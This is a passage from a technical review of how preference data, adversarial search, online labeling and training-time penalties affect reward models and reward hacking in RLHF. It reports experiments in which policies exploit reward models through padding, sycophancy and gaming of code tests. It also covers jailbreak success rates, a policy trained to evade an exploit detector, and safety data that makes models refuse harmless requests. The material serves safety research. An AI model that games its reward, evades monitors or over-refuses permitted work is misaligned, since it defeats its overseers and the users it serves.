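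Experiments also give a reason not to collect only hard pairs, where the two responses are close in quality. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorted HH-RLHF pairs into robust, non-robust and ambiguous preferences, and reward models generalized better from the robust ones. The information formula assumes that labelers err at the Bradley-Terry rate, so if careless or systematic errors are more common on hard pairs, those pairs are worth less than the formula implies.

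### What the other comparisons lose

With a fixed labeling budget, every pair spent on bad behavior is one fewer for everything else. Statistical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so if a share $s$ of the budget goes to bad behavior, error on the remaining comparisons is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-s}}.$$

The error rises by 2.6 percent if the share is 5 percent, by about 12 percent if it is 20 percent, and by 41 percent if it is half.

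The best share depends on how much the errors matter. Suppose errors on bad behavior have weight $w$, errors on everything else have weight $1-w$, and all labels are equally informative. Minimizing the weighted squared error gives

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \sqrt{\frac{w}{1-w}}.$$

If $w$ is 1 percent, about 9 percent of the budget should go to bad behavior, rising to a third if $w$ is 20 percent. Rare failures should therefore get a larger share of the budget than their weight. But $w$ should reflect how often the trained policy would misbehave and how bad that would be, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

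This calculation treats the two groups of comparisons as separate. If they share features, pairs about bad behavior may also improve other scores, and the penalty is below 12 percent. But the two groups can also interfere with each other. Tanwar and Atanasova found that reward models trained only on helpfulness and ones trained only on harmlessness shared about half of their most active neurons. Copying the activity of these shared neurons into a model trained on both goals tended to push its judgments one way if the activity came from the helpfulness model and the other way if it came from the harmlessness model. Even when models trained on both goals ranked responses correctly, their scores were closer to zero than those of the single-goal models.

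### Experiments on reward models

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) gives the most direct measurements of how reward models improve with more safety data. It trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, using pairs of answers to questions about images. These are their accuracies:

| Training pairs | Ranking by helpfulness | Ranking by harm | Telling safe from unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.2% | 54.5% | 66.1% |
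| 10,000 | 83.6% | 76.6% | 87.8% |
| 15,000 | 84.5% | 79.3% | 87.8% |
| 30,000 | 86.3% | 80.4% | 89.7% |

With 5,000 pairs, the harm model ranked responses little better than chance, while the helpfulness model was already close to its final accuracy. Increasing the data from 5,000 to 10,000 pairs helped the harm model greatly, but going from 15,000 to 30,000 added about one point. The first jump is so abrupt that too few training steps may explain part of it. At every size, telling safe from unsafe was easier than ranking by harm, which fits the idea that a model can learn whether a response is safe before it learns how harmful it is.

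The same share of bad examples can be enough for some harms and too small for others. Tanwar and Atanasova's earlier tests included reward models trained on all of HH-RLHF, in which roughly a quarter of the pairs are red-team pairs. These models usually preferred the refusal when a request was offensive, but not when it was dangerous.

In *Think Twice* (2025), leaving out the only dataset with safety examples led to a 5.0-point drop on RMB, a reward model benchmark that tests both helpfulness and harmlessness. Leaving out a general dataset, HelpSteer3, led to a 4.4-point drop, so most of the 5.0-point drop might not be specific to safety.

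In earlier work, *Llama 2* (2023) reported that its reward models generally became more accurate as Meta collected more preferences each week, with no sign yet of leveling off. But Meta didn't design the weekly batches to separate the effect of examples of rare failures from that of ordinary comparisons.

### Experiments on policies

Results for policies answer a different question, because a policy can be safe for reasons unrelated to a reward model's accuracy. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, trained a small Qwen model with DPO on different amounts of PKU-SafeRLHF data. One series used pairs of every type, and the other used only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Attacks that told the model not to refuse succeeded 34.9 percent of the time before training, and this often afterward:

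| Training pairs | All types | One safe, one unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (all types) or 5,406 (safe and unsafe) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – |

The 5,406 clear pairs did better than the full dataset of 63,094 pairs they came from. Two thousand clear pairs did about as well as 40,000 pairs of all types. This fits the earlier point that pairs of two harmful answers don't teach a model to refuse.

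This result may still be consistent with the idea that models learn little from obvious failures. The test measures whether the model complies, which is a matter of ranking, and not how finely it distinguishes degrees of harm. After training on all 5,406 clear pairs, the small Qwen model also refused more harmless requests designed to look dangerous, 69.2 percent compared with 47.6 percent before. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same pairs, refused slightly fewer than before.

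The table can't show how many examples the model needs in principle because, as Guan and colleagues note, larger datasets also meant more training. They made two passes over each dataset with up to 256 pairs per update, so the model got only about two updates from 100 pairs and more than 40 from 5,406. A hundred pairs might have had a larger effect with smaller batches.

The same experiments give some evidence that training on one kind of harm can help with another. On requests about physical harm, attacks on the small Qwen model succeeded 45.3 percent of the time before training. The rate fell to 30.2 percent after training on 1,500 pairs about physical harm and to 32.0 percent after training on 1,500 pairs about toxicity. Pairs about cybercrime lowered it less, to 40.0 percent, but there were only 787 of them.

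Tan and colleagues added varying amounts of safety data to about 260,000 general examples and found that different kinds of risk need different amounts. For requests with harmful intent but no openly harmful content, about 3,000 examples were enough, and more made little difference. For requests where the model must know a harmful fact or term, such as the name of a banned drug, safety kept improving up to 100,000 examples. They attribute this larger need to gaps in the model's knowledge. When they let the model look up information and review its own answer, its safety score on such requests rose from 72.9 to 90.1 percent without additional preference pairs.

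Adding safety data can also reduce general ability. On Llama-3-8B, ordinary DPO with 20,000 safety examples raised the share of safe responses to difficult real queries from 53.8 to 70.9 percent and left average performance on general benchmarks unchanged. With 60,000 examples, about 19 percent of the mixture, safety rose to 77.6 percent, but the general average fell from 67.3 to 59.8. A mixture with 14,000 safety examples selected by type, about 5 percent of the total, reached 90.2 percent safety with no loss of general ability. Tan and colleagues also changed the training method for that run, so the improvement can't be attributed to the choice of examples alone.

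The share of safety examples can matter even when their number is fixed. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) combined 4,000 examples of safe answers to harmful requests with between 4,000 and 20,000 general examples. More general data preserved more general ability but reduced the gain in safety. This was supervised training on good answers, not preference learning, so it is weak evidence about a reward model's errors. The best-known small percentage also comes from supervised training. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi and colleagues found that LLaMA models became substantially safer when about 3 percent of their training examples, a few hundred in all, were safety demonstrations. Too many safety demonstrations led the models to refuse harmless requests.

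Even when a dataset has enough bad examples, later training can undo their benefit. When Guan and colleagues trained their DPO models further on 20,000 harmless instructions and responses, the average success rate of one jailbreak across three models rose from 2.7 to 43.6 percent.

### Why the strength of optimization changes the answer

A developer can ignore a failure only if it is rare enough, and that threshold depends on $\beta$. Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores a failure two points above good answers. At the KL-regularized optimum, the failure's odds against good answers rise by a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$. The table shows how rare such a failure can be before training and still reach one response for every 100 good answers afterward. It also shows how many responses a developer would need to sample before training to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure.

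| β | Increase in odds | Starting frequency, relative to good answers | Responses needed to see it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times | 1 in 740 | 2,200 |
| 0.5 | 55 times | 1 in 5,500 | 16,000 |
| 0.2 | 22,000 times | 1 in 2.2 million | 6.6 million |
| 0.1 | 490 million times | 1 in 49 billion | 150 billion |

Real training often stops before the optimum, so the lower rows probably overstate the danger. They still show that a sample large enough for weak optimization can be far too small for strong optimization. Ordinary sampling would find this failure easily at $\beta = 1$, but no practical amount of it would at $\beta = 0.1$, so the developer has to anticipate the failure, limit the optimization or rely on the reward model to generalize.

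How many bad examples are enough depends on how many distinct kinds of failure there are, how similar they are and how strongly training optimizes the score, so no single percentage fits every dataset. The same 6,000 pairs from deliberate sampling would be 4 percent of a mixture of 150,000 pairs, about the size of Olmo 3's, but only 0.02 percent of the 26 million pairs used to train *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

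## Does adding failures on purpose make a reward model reliable?

Adding deliberately generated failures makes a reward model harder to exploit, so policy training can run longer before quality falls. But so far, it hasn't made any reward model reliable under continued optimization. In the most direct test, a policy trained against a reward model repaired this way still got worse, partly through exploits that weren't in the data.

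### Labeling behavior before it happens

Researchers tried the idea before applying it to language models. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) aimed to teach simulated agents what counts as unsafe without letting them do anything unsafe. Their method first uses random behavior to learn how an environment works. It then makes up sequences of events, and a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.

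The method generates four kinds of sequence: those that several reward models disagree about, those unlike anything labeled so far, those with the lowest predicted reward, and those with the highest. The lowest-reward sequences add examples of danger that a competent agent would rarely run into. If the user labels a highest-reward sequence as unsafe, the developer has caught an exploit before any agent could learn it.

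In a navigation task, the resulting reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and the agent never entered one. Reward models trained with earlier methods recognized none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. Simulated users supplied the labels, so the experiments don't show how well people would judge such sequences. Reddy and colleagues also had to decide how realistic the sequences should be, because users can't make sense of unrealistic ones, but requiring too much realism keeps the search from finding anything unusual.

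### Searching where two reward models disagree

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-RM, an adversarial training method for language models. It trains a separate policy to write responses that one reward model scores above average and a second scores very low. The researchers keep only the responses whose two scores differ by an unusually large amount. Each becomes the rejected response in a new preference pair, which no person labels. The preferred response is an ordinary one that the first reward model also scores above average.

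Disagreement replaces a label here, so it has to track quality. To check this, Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on labels from a larger "gold" reward model, then compared their disagreement with the gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses from the search. Strong disagreement is a good reason to distrust a response, but weak disagreement is little evidence about its quality. This is also a reason against using ensemble disagreement as a penalty throughout policy training, where most responses are ordinary.

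The search worked on three leading reward models. Human judges agreed that the adversarial response was worse in 100, 83 and 79 percent of pairs. One model overrated responses that repeated the prompt, another overrated long text with nonsense in the middle, and the third overrated text without punctuation. The exploits carried over weakly or not at all from one reward model to another, so a developer can't rely on a shared list of failures.

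To repair a reward model, the researchers added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, retrained the model from scratch and repeated the search. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained with the repaired reward model continued to improve on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. In the test with a gold reward model, the best policy was only slightly better than before, so most of the benefit came from avoiding the later decline. Two rounds tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU hours.

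Adding more than about 1,000 generated pairs made the trained policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits to these pairs because they are too similar to each other.

### Building failures from existing pairs

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, which finds a reward model's errors without using a second reward model. It starts from a policy that reliably writes good responses, or one that reliably writes bad ones, so the correct label is known from the choice of policy. It then uses the reward model's own scores to steer that policy toward responses the reward model scores wrongly. This finds both good responses that score too low and bad responses that score too high.

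Pathmanathan and Huang generate variants of only 5 percent of the training pairs. They choose the pairs that the reward model fits best, because their earlier work suggested that these have the most influence. Adding two new pairs for each one increased the HH-RLHF training set from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs and the BeaverTails set from 73,907 to 81,297. A competing method called RRM, which mixes in responses to other prompts, needs eight times the original number of pairs.

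In a robustness test, another model altered good responses by padding them, repeating harmful words, or misspelling or capitalizing those words. On both datasets, reward models trained with REFORM lost less accuracy on average than those trained with RRM or standard training, though they did slightly worse on capitals. With REFORM, accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on HH-RLHF and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs, each of these figures has a standard error of about 2 points, so the true drops may be close to zero.

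The new pairs helped only when the model trained on them together with the old ones. When Pathmanathan and Huang trained the finished BeaverTails reward model further on the failures alone, its accuracy fell to 51.5 percent, little better than guessing. Adding a term to preserve the model's internal representations raised this only to 52.3 percent.

REFORM's examples could make the reward model more tolerant of garbled text. They include refusals with scrambled spelling and capitals, which the reward model correctly learns to score above a harmful answer. Pathmanathan and Huang reply that the KL penalty will keep a policy from starting to produce such text. This is reasonable as long as garbled text scores no higher than clean text, but a KL penalty is weak protection if it does. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that their reward models are universally robust, because generating every possible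 failure could be intractable.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to reward models that check reasoning step by step. One model learns to corrupt correct steps more and more subtly, while the reward model learns to detect the errors. This suits tasks where a step can be verified as correct, but there is no equivalent way to verify that a counselor sounds slightly too eager to explain themselves.

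### A repair that failed

Baldo and colleagues tried to repair the counseling reward model that could be exploited by, for example, opening replies with "Okay". In another run, they had used a language model to list 20 behaviors that this reward model seemed to encourage, including asking several questions at once and giving unrequested lectures on how a technique works.

They built about 15,000 pairs from that run's responses. Each pair contained two responses to the same prompt, one with none of the listed behaviors and the other with at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so pairs, trained a new reward model on the combined set, and trained a policy against that model.

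The new reward model's test accuracy was 78.61 percent, compared with 78.48 percent for the old one. The policy still overoptimized, even though about a third of the dataset now showed exploits, far more than in Adv-RM or REFORM. During policy training, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising.

Baldo and colleagues describe the exploits found in this run as mostly different from the earlier ones. A comparison of the two lists supports this, but it also shows that some old exploits survived. At least six of the 15 behaviors on the new list closely match ones on the first. They include asking several questions in one reply, restating what the patient just said, and offering a menu of possible answers. Among the new exploits were abrupt replies such as "Night." Much of the first list was about padding, so the added pairs may have taught the reward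 model to favor short replies, which the policy then took too far. (A language model wrote both lists and sometimes gave similar behaviors different names, so the counts are rough.)

The test accuracy doesn't show whether the new reward model learned to reject the listed exploits. That would require testing it on new pairs that differ mainly in those exploits. If it failed, the training pairs didn't teach it to reject the exploits well enough. If it passed, the policy must have found variants that the training pairs didn't cover.

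The choice of preferred responses may also have contributed. They had to score above the 75th percentile under the original reward model, so they probably had whatever unlisted habits that model overrated. The new reward model would then have learned to prefer those habits too. Adv-RM has a weaker form of this problem, because its preferred responses only have to score above average.

### Penalizing exploits during training

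The alternative that Baldo and colleagues propose leaves the reward model alone and subtracts penalties as exploits appear:

$$r_t(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\sum_{j\in\mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y), \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

Here $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the list of penalties in force at step $t$, and $h_j$ is 1 if a judge model finds behavior $j$ in the response and 0 otherwise. Every five steps, a larger language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and may add one penalty. A penalty is dropped when none of the responses sampled at a step triggers it. These are the benchmark scores:

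| Training | Counseling, best | Counseling, final | Fiction, best | Fiction, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The counseling scale runs from 1 to 6 and the fiction scale from 0 to 100. The same language model wrote the penalties and judged the counseling benchmark, which could have favored the method. But two other judges rated the same conversations and found gaps at least as large late in training. Scores improved most on whether replies sounded natural and free of templates. Late in training, replies averaged 2.52 on this measure with the reward model alone and 3.66 with the penalties added.

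Without penalties, over 90 percent of the final counseling replies showed at least one listed behavior, and the average reply showed more than four. With penalties, the average was below two. In fiction, habits also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. Without penalties, the share of reasoning passages that named the online forum behind the prompts rose from 1 to 59 percent.

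Baldo and colleagues also tried training on several turns of conversation at once, so that the reward model's input would include any repetition by the policy. Training with the reward model alone still led to a decline, with some of the same exploits. Penalties helped both in that setting and with the retrained reward model.

A penalty can be as narrow as a preference pair. Replies beginning with "Okay" became more common as quickly as in ordinary training until a penalty explicitly covering them was added. But adding a penalty takes a few training steps, while repairing a reward model takes a new dataset and a new run. Penalties can also expire, which suits habits that are harmless in one reply but annoying when they appear in most replies. A preference pair that rejects "Okay" trains the reward model to mark it down every time.

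The method is much less suited to rare failures. It accepts a penalty only if the behavior appears in responses to at least two of the 16 sampled prompts. If a behavior occurs independently in 10 percent of responses, a sample of 32 responses has about an 84 percent chance of meeting that threshold. At 1 percent, the chance is only 4 percent. Some behaviors, such as giving instructions for a serious crime, are unacceptable even at rates too low for this method to detect reliably.

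### The same failures used in two ways

Do discovered failures help more as training pairs or as a check during policy training? Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested this directly. They trained one model to exploit a reward model and, alongside it, a detector that reads the reward model's internal representations to recognize exploits. The first model also learned to evade the detector, so each had to improve as the other did. During later policy training, the detector scaled down the reward of suspicious responses. In a separate run, the researchers used the same exploits to retrain the reward model instead. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

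| Training | Sycophantic answers | Summary length in tokens | Gaming of code tests | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before policy training | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 44.8 |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 79.2 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 72.8 |
| Reward model retrained on the exploits | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 70.4 |
| Detector during training | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 78.6 |

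Retraining on the exploits undid about 73 percent of the rise in sycophancy and 46 percent of the rise in test gaming. The detector undid about 93 and 73 percent, respectively, with almost no loss of helpfulness. Two other base models showed the same pattern. So adding failures to the data helped considerably, but using them as a check during training helped more.

Adv-RM did worse than retraining on these exploits. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to shared blind spots, which also limit ensembles, and Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge the limitation.

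The detector has weaknesses too. It multiplies the reward by a number between 0 and 1, which lowers a positive score but raises a negative one toward zero. The method therefore depends on the reward's arbitrary zero point. The detector also stays fixed during policy training, so the policy might learn to get around it in a longer run, although Beigi and colleagues argue that it has already faced a model trained to evade it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that even updating the evaluator isn't enough if the policy and the evaluator merely settle on exploits that are harder to see.

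### Testing with a different search

When Adv-RM's search stops finding failures, the reward model may be generally robust, or it may have learned only what that search tends to produce. Testing it with a different search can help tell these apart. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models on several kinds of altered text and tested each one on the others. These are some of the success rates of the attacks:

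| Trained on | Typos and word shuffling | Plausible word swaps | Inserted irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altered text | 93.3% | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| Typos and word shuffling | 67.0% | 96.0% | 1.8% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 98.7% | 2.2% |
| Four methods combined | 62.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

In the first two columns, an attack succeeds if it makes a rejected response score higher than the good one. In the last column, it succeeds if the irrelevant sentence raises a good response's score. Training on one kind of alteration helped most against that same kind. Plausible word swaps succeeded at least 96 percent of the time, regardless of the training.

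The repaired reward models were harder to attack. With the combined training, attacks using plausible word swaps took 83 steps on average, up from 49. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 steps and found that smaller limits made reward models look more robust than they were. A failed attack is therefore good evidence only that the model resists attacks of about the same kind and effort.

The more robust reward model improved policy training modestly. On two benchmarks combined, a judge model chose the policy trained with it in about 46 percent of comparisons and the policy trained with the ordinary reward model in 39 to 43 percent, with the rest tied. Policies trained with the more robust reward model also tended to stay closer to the reference policy.

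REFORM's robustness test is less circular than rerunning Adv-RM's search, because a separate model altered the responses. But all four alterations change the surface of the text, and so do some of REFORM's own examples. Neither test resembles a long training run in which the policy can change the content of its responses as well as their style.

Some repairs do generalize. Beigi and colleagues found that a detector trained on one task could help suppress exploits on another. Exploits also spread between tasks. A model rewarded only for exploits in coding became 22.5 percent more sycophantic.

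### Why a patched reward model can fail again

Whether a repair generalizes depends partly on which features the reward model can use. The earlier reward model had a single feature, for sounding confident, and after 5,000 pairs it scored the good response 1, the mediocre one 0 and the bad one 3. Suppose a developer adds pairs in which the good response beats the bad one. In every new pair, the less confident response is preferred, but about 2,400 of the original pairs compare a good response with a mediocre one and favor the more confident response.

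With 500 new pairs, the fitted weight on confidence falls from 1 to about 0.05. The bad response still ranks first, but the scores are so close that the policy learns very little from them. With more than about 555 new pairs, the weight turns negative, so the mediocre response outranks the good one. At 1,000 pairs and $\beta = 0.2$, the policy would give mediocre responses about 86 percent of the time, up from 60 percent before training. No number of new pairs produces the right ranking. The curt replies in the counseling experiment may reflect a similar overcorrection, in that case for padding.

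If the reward model also had a feature that only the bad responses share, a few dozen pairs would be enough. Real reward models have many features, so they probably fall between these extremes. A developer can improve the odds by collecting failures that vary in everything except the fault, along with good responses that look like the failures.

A preference pair also doesn't specify which of its two scores should change. The reward model can fit a new pair by raising the preferred response's score, which may leave the failure scored above other good answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, address this problem in simulated control tasks. Their method learns a correction to a handwritten reward function. It favors lowering the score of rejected behavior and mostly preserves the function where it already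 agrees with the labels. After each correction, they train a new policy, compare its behavior with a reference policy's, and collect more labels.

The method matched or beat the alternatives on every benchmark tested and needed substantially fewer labels. But it is designed for cases where the original reward function is wrong in only a few places, which makes patching easier. A reward model learned from preferences may have small errors almost everywhere.

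Even a repair that covers most of a region may only delay the problem. Suppose the bad type in the three-response example consists of ten unrelated variants. Each has a starting probability of 1 in 100,000 and a mistaken score of 3. A developer finds nine of them and corrects their scores to −5. Bad responses then make up this share of the trained policy's output:

| β | No repair | Nine of ten variants repaired |
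|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15.7% | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 84.5% | 35.3% |
| 0.1 | Nearly all | Nearly all |

The repair helps a lot at $\beta = 0.3$ but makes almost no difference at $\beta = 0.1$. Bad responses overtake good ones when $\beta$ falls below about 0.19, compared with 0.24 before the repair, so removing 90 percent of the failures allows only slightly stronger optimization.

The positive results for Adv-RM and the failure in counseling could both hold, because Bukharin and colleagues measured how much longer training could run, while Baldo and colleagues tested whether quality would still decline over 200 steps. A repair can double the useful length of a run and still not prevent a decline within those 200 steps. The step counts aren't comparable, because the counseling runs used larger batches and twice the learning rate.

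Repeatedly patching failures doesn't necessarily stop new ones from appearing. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes simulations in which a language model looks for loopholes in rules, such as those for drug patents and credit cards, and each round adds patches. In five environments, the best scores leveled off early, but new loopholes kept accumulating through all 100 rounds. Many patches targeted the surface wording of an exploit, and later versions complied with the new wording but worked the same way. These rewards came from written rules, so the result is only an analogy for learned reward models. Similarly, the counseling policy kept asking several questions at once after thousands of new pairs had marked such habits as worse.

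## Is it better to collect labels as the policy changes?

Labels usually improve the reward model more when developers collect them during training, because they correct its errors on the responses the policy now produces. In one experiment, fewer than 20,000 such labels were as effective as 200,000 labels on the starting model's responses. But labelers see a failure only after the policy produces it, so developers still need to create examples of failures that stay rare during training.

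### Labels that follow the policy

In online collection, labelers compare responses sampled from the policy while it is still training. In the three-response example, training at $\beta = 0.2$ produced a policy that gave bad responses 84.5 percent of the time. If the developer collects labels for 64 pairs from that policy, about 17 of them will compare a good response with a bad one. Labelers almost always prefer the good one, so these comparisons are enough to correct the ranking. Getting as many of them from the reference policy would take more than 200,000 pairs.

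If labels arrive throughout training, the developer can catch the failure much earlier. Suppose labelers see $m$ responses in each batch and training multiplies the failure's frequency by $g$ from one batch to the next. By the time the frequency reaches $f$, they have seen about $mfg/(g-1)$ examples on average. Setting this to 3, for a 95 percent chance of at least one example, gives

$$f \approx \frac{3(g-1)}{mg}.$$

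If a failure's frequency grows by 10 percent per batch, labelers who see 128 responses per batch will probably see the failure before it reaches 0.2 percent of responses. If the frequency doubles with each batch, they will probably see it before it reaches about 1.2 percent. These thresholds don't depend on the failure's starting frequency, whereas the sample size needed for a fixed dataset does. This advantage disappears if the policy changes a lot between batches, because the failure can then go from 0.01 to 84.5 percent of responses before any new labels are collected.

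### What theory says about online data

Huang and colleagues, in their paper on imperfect reward models, set an offline and an online guarantee side by side. For rewards between 0 and $R$ and $n$ labeled pairs, leaving out constants and logarithms, the losses are at most

$$\text{offline: } e^{2R}\,\frac{C^{\pi}}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{online: } R\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}}{n}}.$$

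The offline loss is relative to a target policy $\pi$, and $C^\pi$ measures how well the dataset covers that policy. The online loss is an average over the policies used during training. Coverability, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, is the smallest maximum density ratio that any single data distribution could achieve across all candidate policies, so it depends on those policies and not on the dataset. In the three-response example, it is at most 3, because an even mix of the three types keeps the ratio at or below 3 for every policy. With data from the reference policy, the maximum ratio for "always bad" is 10,000.

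Coverability can be far larger when computed over exact texts instead of three types, up to the earlier cap of $e^{R/\beta}$ on density ratios. For rewards between 0 and 1, that cap is about 150 at $\beta = 0.2$.

The online guarantee comes from *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduces XPO, a variant of DPO that collects new preference pairs as it trains. XPO is optimistic rather than pessimistic, meaning it favors responses whose value is uncertain. An optimistic learner would try the unlabeled bad response because it might be excellent, get a label showing that it is terrible, and drop it. This fills the gap in coverage, but the policy has to produce the bad response to get the label.

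Huang and colleagues also prove that improving the policy improves its coverage of the optimal one. Let $J_\beta$ be the average reward minus the KL penalty, and $\pi^*$ the policy that maximizes it. If $\pi$ is one of the candidate policies, the average density ratio of $\pi^*$ to $\pi$ is at most

$$1 + K\,\frac{J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\pi)}{\beta}, \qquad K = \frac{(x-1)^2}{x-1-\log x}, \quad x = e^{2R/\beta}.$$

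For rewards between 0 and 1, a policy that falls short by 0.05 has a ratio of at most about 1.5 at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.2$ the limit is about 5,500, so the guarantee is useful only when the penalty is strong. The guarantee also concerns coverage of the best policy, not coverage of bad behavior, which usually gets worse as a policy improves because its responses contain less bad behavior.

Guarantees of this type limit the average loss, but *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that single errors can still occur. If a bad response scores 6 points lower than a good one, as in the example, an average loss of 0.01 points still allows one bad response in 600. A service that answers a million prompts a day could give about 1,700 bad responses a day and stay within that limit.

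### One round of active collection

Online collection determines which policy the responses come from. Active collection goes further by choosing which of those responses to compare. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe a Google DeepMind system that does both. Its policy is a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and each round has five steps:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
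2. The reward model scores them. It has 100 small extra networks, called heads, which share one language model but start from different random weights. For any two responses, each head gives its own probability that a labeler would prefer the first.
3. For each prompt, the system selects the pair on which these 100 probabilities have the largest variance.
4. A labeler chooses the better response in each selected pair.
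5. The system updates the reward model on the 64 new labels, then updates the policy with the new scores. The policy update also uses the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, along with responses to 64 further prompts that nobody labels.

One of their prompts asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." A label on the first pair would be nearly useless because both responses give the same answer.

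The KL penalty in the policy update pulls the policy toward a moving average of its own recent versions instead of toward the original model. The policy can therefore move far from where it started over hundreds of rounds, and the new labels have to keep the reward model accurate for the policy's new behavior.

Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, even with new labels. To prevent this, they add a small positive constant to the training signal for every response. Without it, the update pushes one response in a pair down as hard as it pushes the other up. The constant may help because pushing down sampled responses can move probability to responses that nobody has sampled, as with DPO.

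### Fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000

Asghari and colleagues compared four methods. The offline method labels pairs of responses from the starting model, fits one reward model and then trains the policy. The periodic method retrains the reward model and policy from scratch after every 400 batches (25,600 labels). It uses all the labels so far and takes new responses from the latest policy. The online method updates both models after every batch but chooses pairs at random. The fourth method is the full system described above.

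All three alternatives did much better than the offline method, and the full system did best. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the win rate against the starting model that the offline method reached with 200,000. Extrapolating from fitted curves, Asghari and colleagues project that one million labels with the full system would work as well as a billion offline labels, which is 5,000 times as many as they had prompts for.

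A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback provided the labels in place of human labelers. The same model was also used to calculate the final win rate, a weakness shared with the earlier gold-model tests. The prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics and other general tasks. The result is strong evidence that online and active collection use labels efficiently, but the experiment didn't measure whether the policy became less likely to do something rare and harmful.

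### Which pair should labelers see?

Which pair of responses is best to label depends on what the labels are for. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) compared several rules for selecting pairs on about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, 30 open models of very different sizes wrote a response. A reward model with 20 heads estimated the responses' scores and the uncertainty in those scores, the rule selected two responses, and a large Qwen model labeled them. The system updated the reward model after every 64 prompts. To test each resulting dataset, the researchers trained a new reward model and a DPO policy on it.

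| Rule | What it selects | Preferred response, average quality | Rejected response, average quality | Reward model gain | Policy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 4.52 | 3.56 | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| InfoMax | The pair whose winner is most uncertain | 3.67 | 3.16 | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| DTS | Two responses that may each be the best | 4.86 | 4.58 | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| DRTS | One that may be the best, one that may be the worst | 4.75 | 1.97 | 31.2 | 12.7 |
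| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible lead | 4.71 | 2.11 | 33.9 | 12.0 |

Quality is on the labeling model's scale from 1 to 5. Gains are in percentage points over the starting model, measured on *RewardBench 2* for the reward model and on four general benchmarks for the policy.

DTS paired excellent responses with each other, and those pairs trained a worse reward model than random pairs did. The two rules that paired strong responses with weak ones did best. DPO policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 of their pairs to match reward models trained on the full original dataset.

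The advantage for policies is solid, but the advantage for reward models is less certain. Over five repeated runs, the reward model gains averaged 27.7 points for DRTS and 28.2 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 27.8 for random pairs in the table. The policy gains in those runs were still 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start from a different goal, which is to get the preferred response right in every pair. A wide confidence interval doesn't matter if all of it favors the same response, so their rule selects the pair with the largest value of

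$$D - |\hat\Delta|,$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated lead and $D$ is half the width of its confidence interval. The value is positive only if the interval includes zero, meaning that either response could still be the better one.

Suppose 100 pairs have unrelated features, and the true lead is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the other. A rule that always selects the widest interval keeps labeling all 100 pairs until it has settled the hardest one. Zhao and Jun prove that, ignoring constants and logarithms, this rule's label count grows like $100/0.1^2 = 10{,}000$, while their own rule's count grows like $100 + 1/0.1^2 = 200$.

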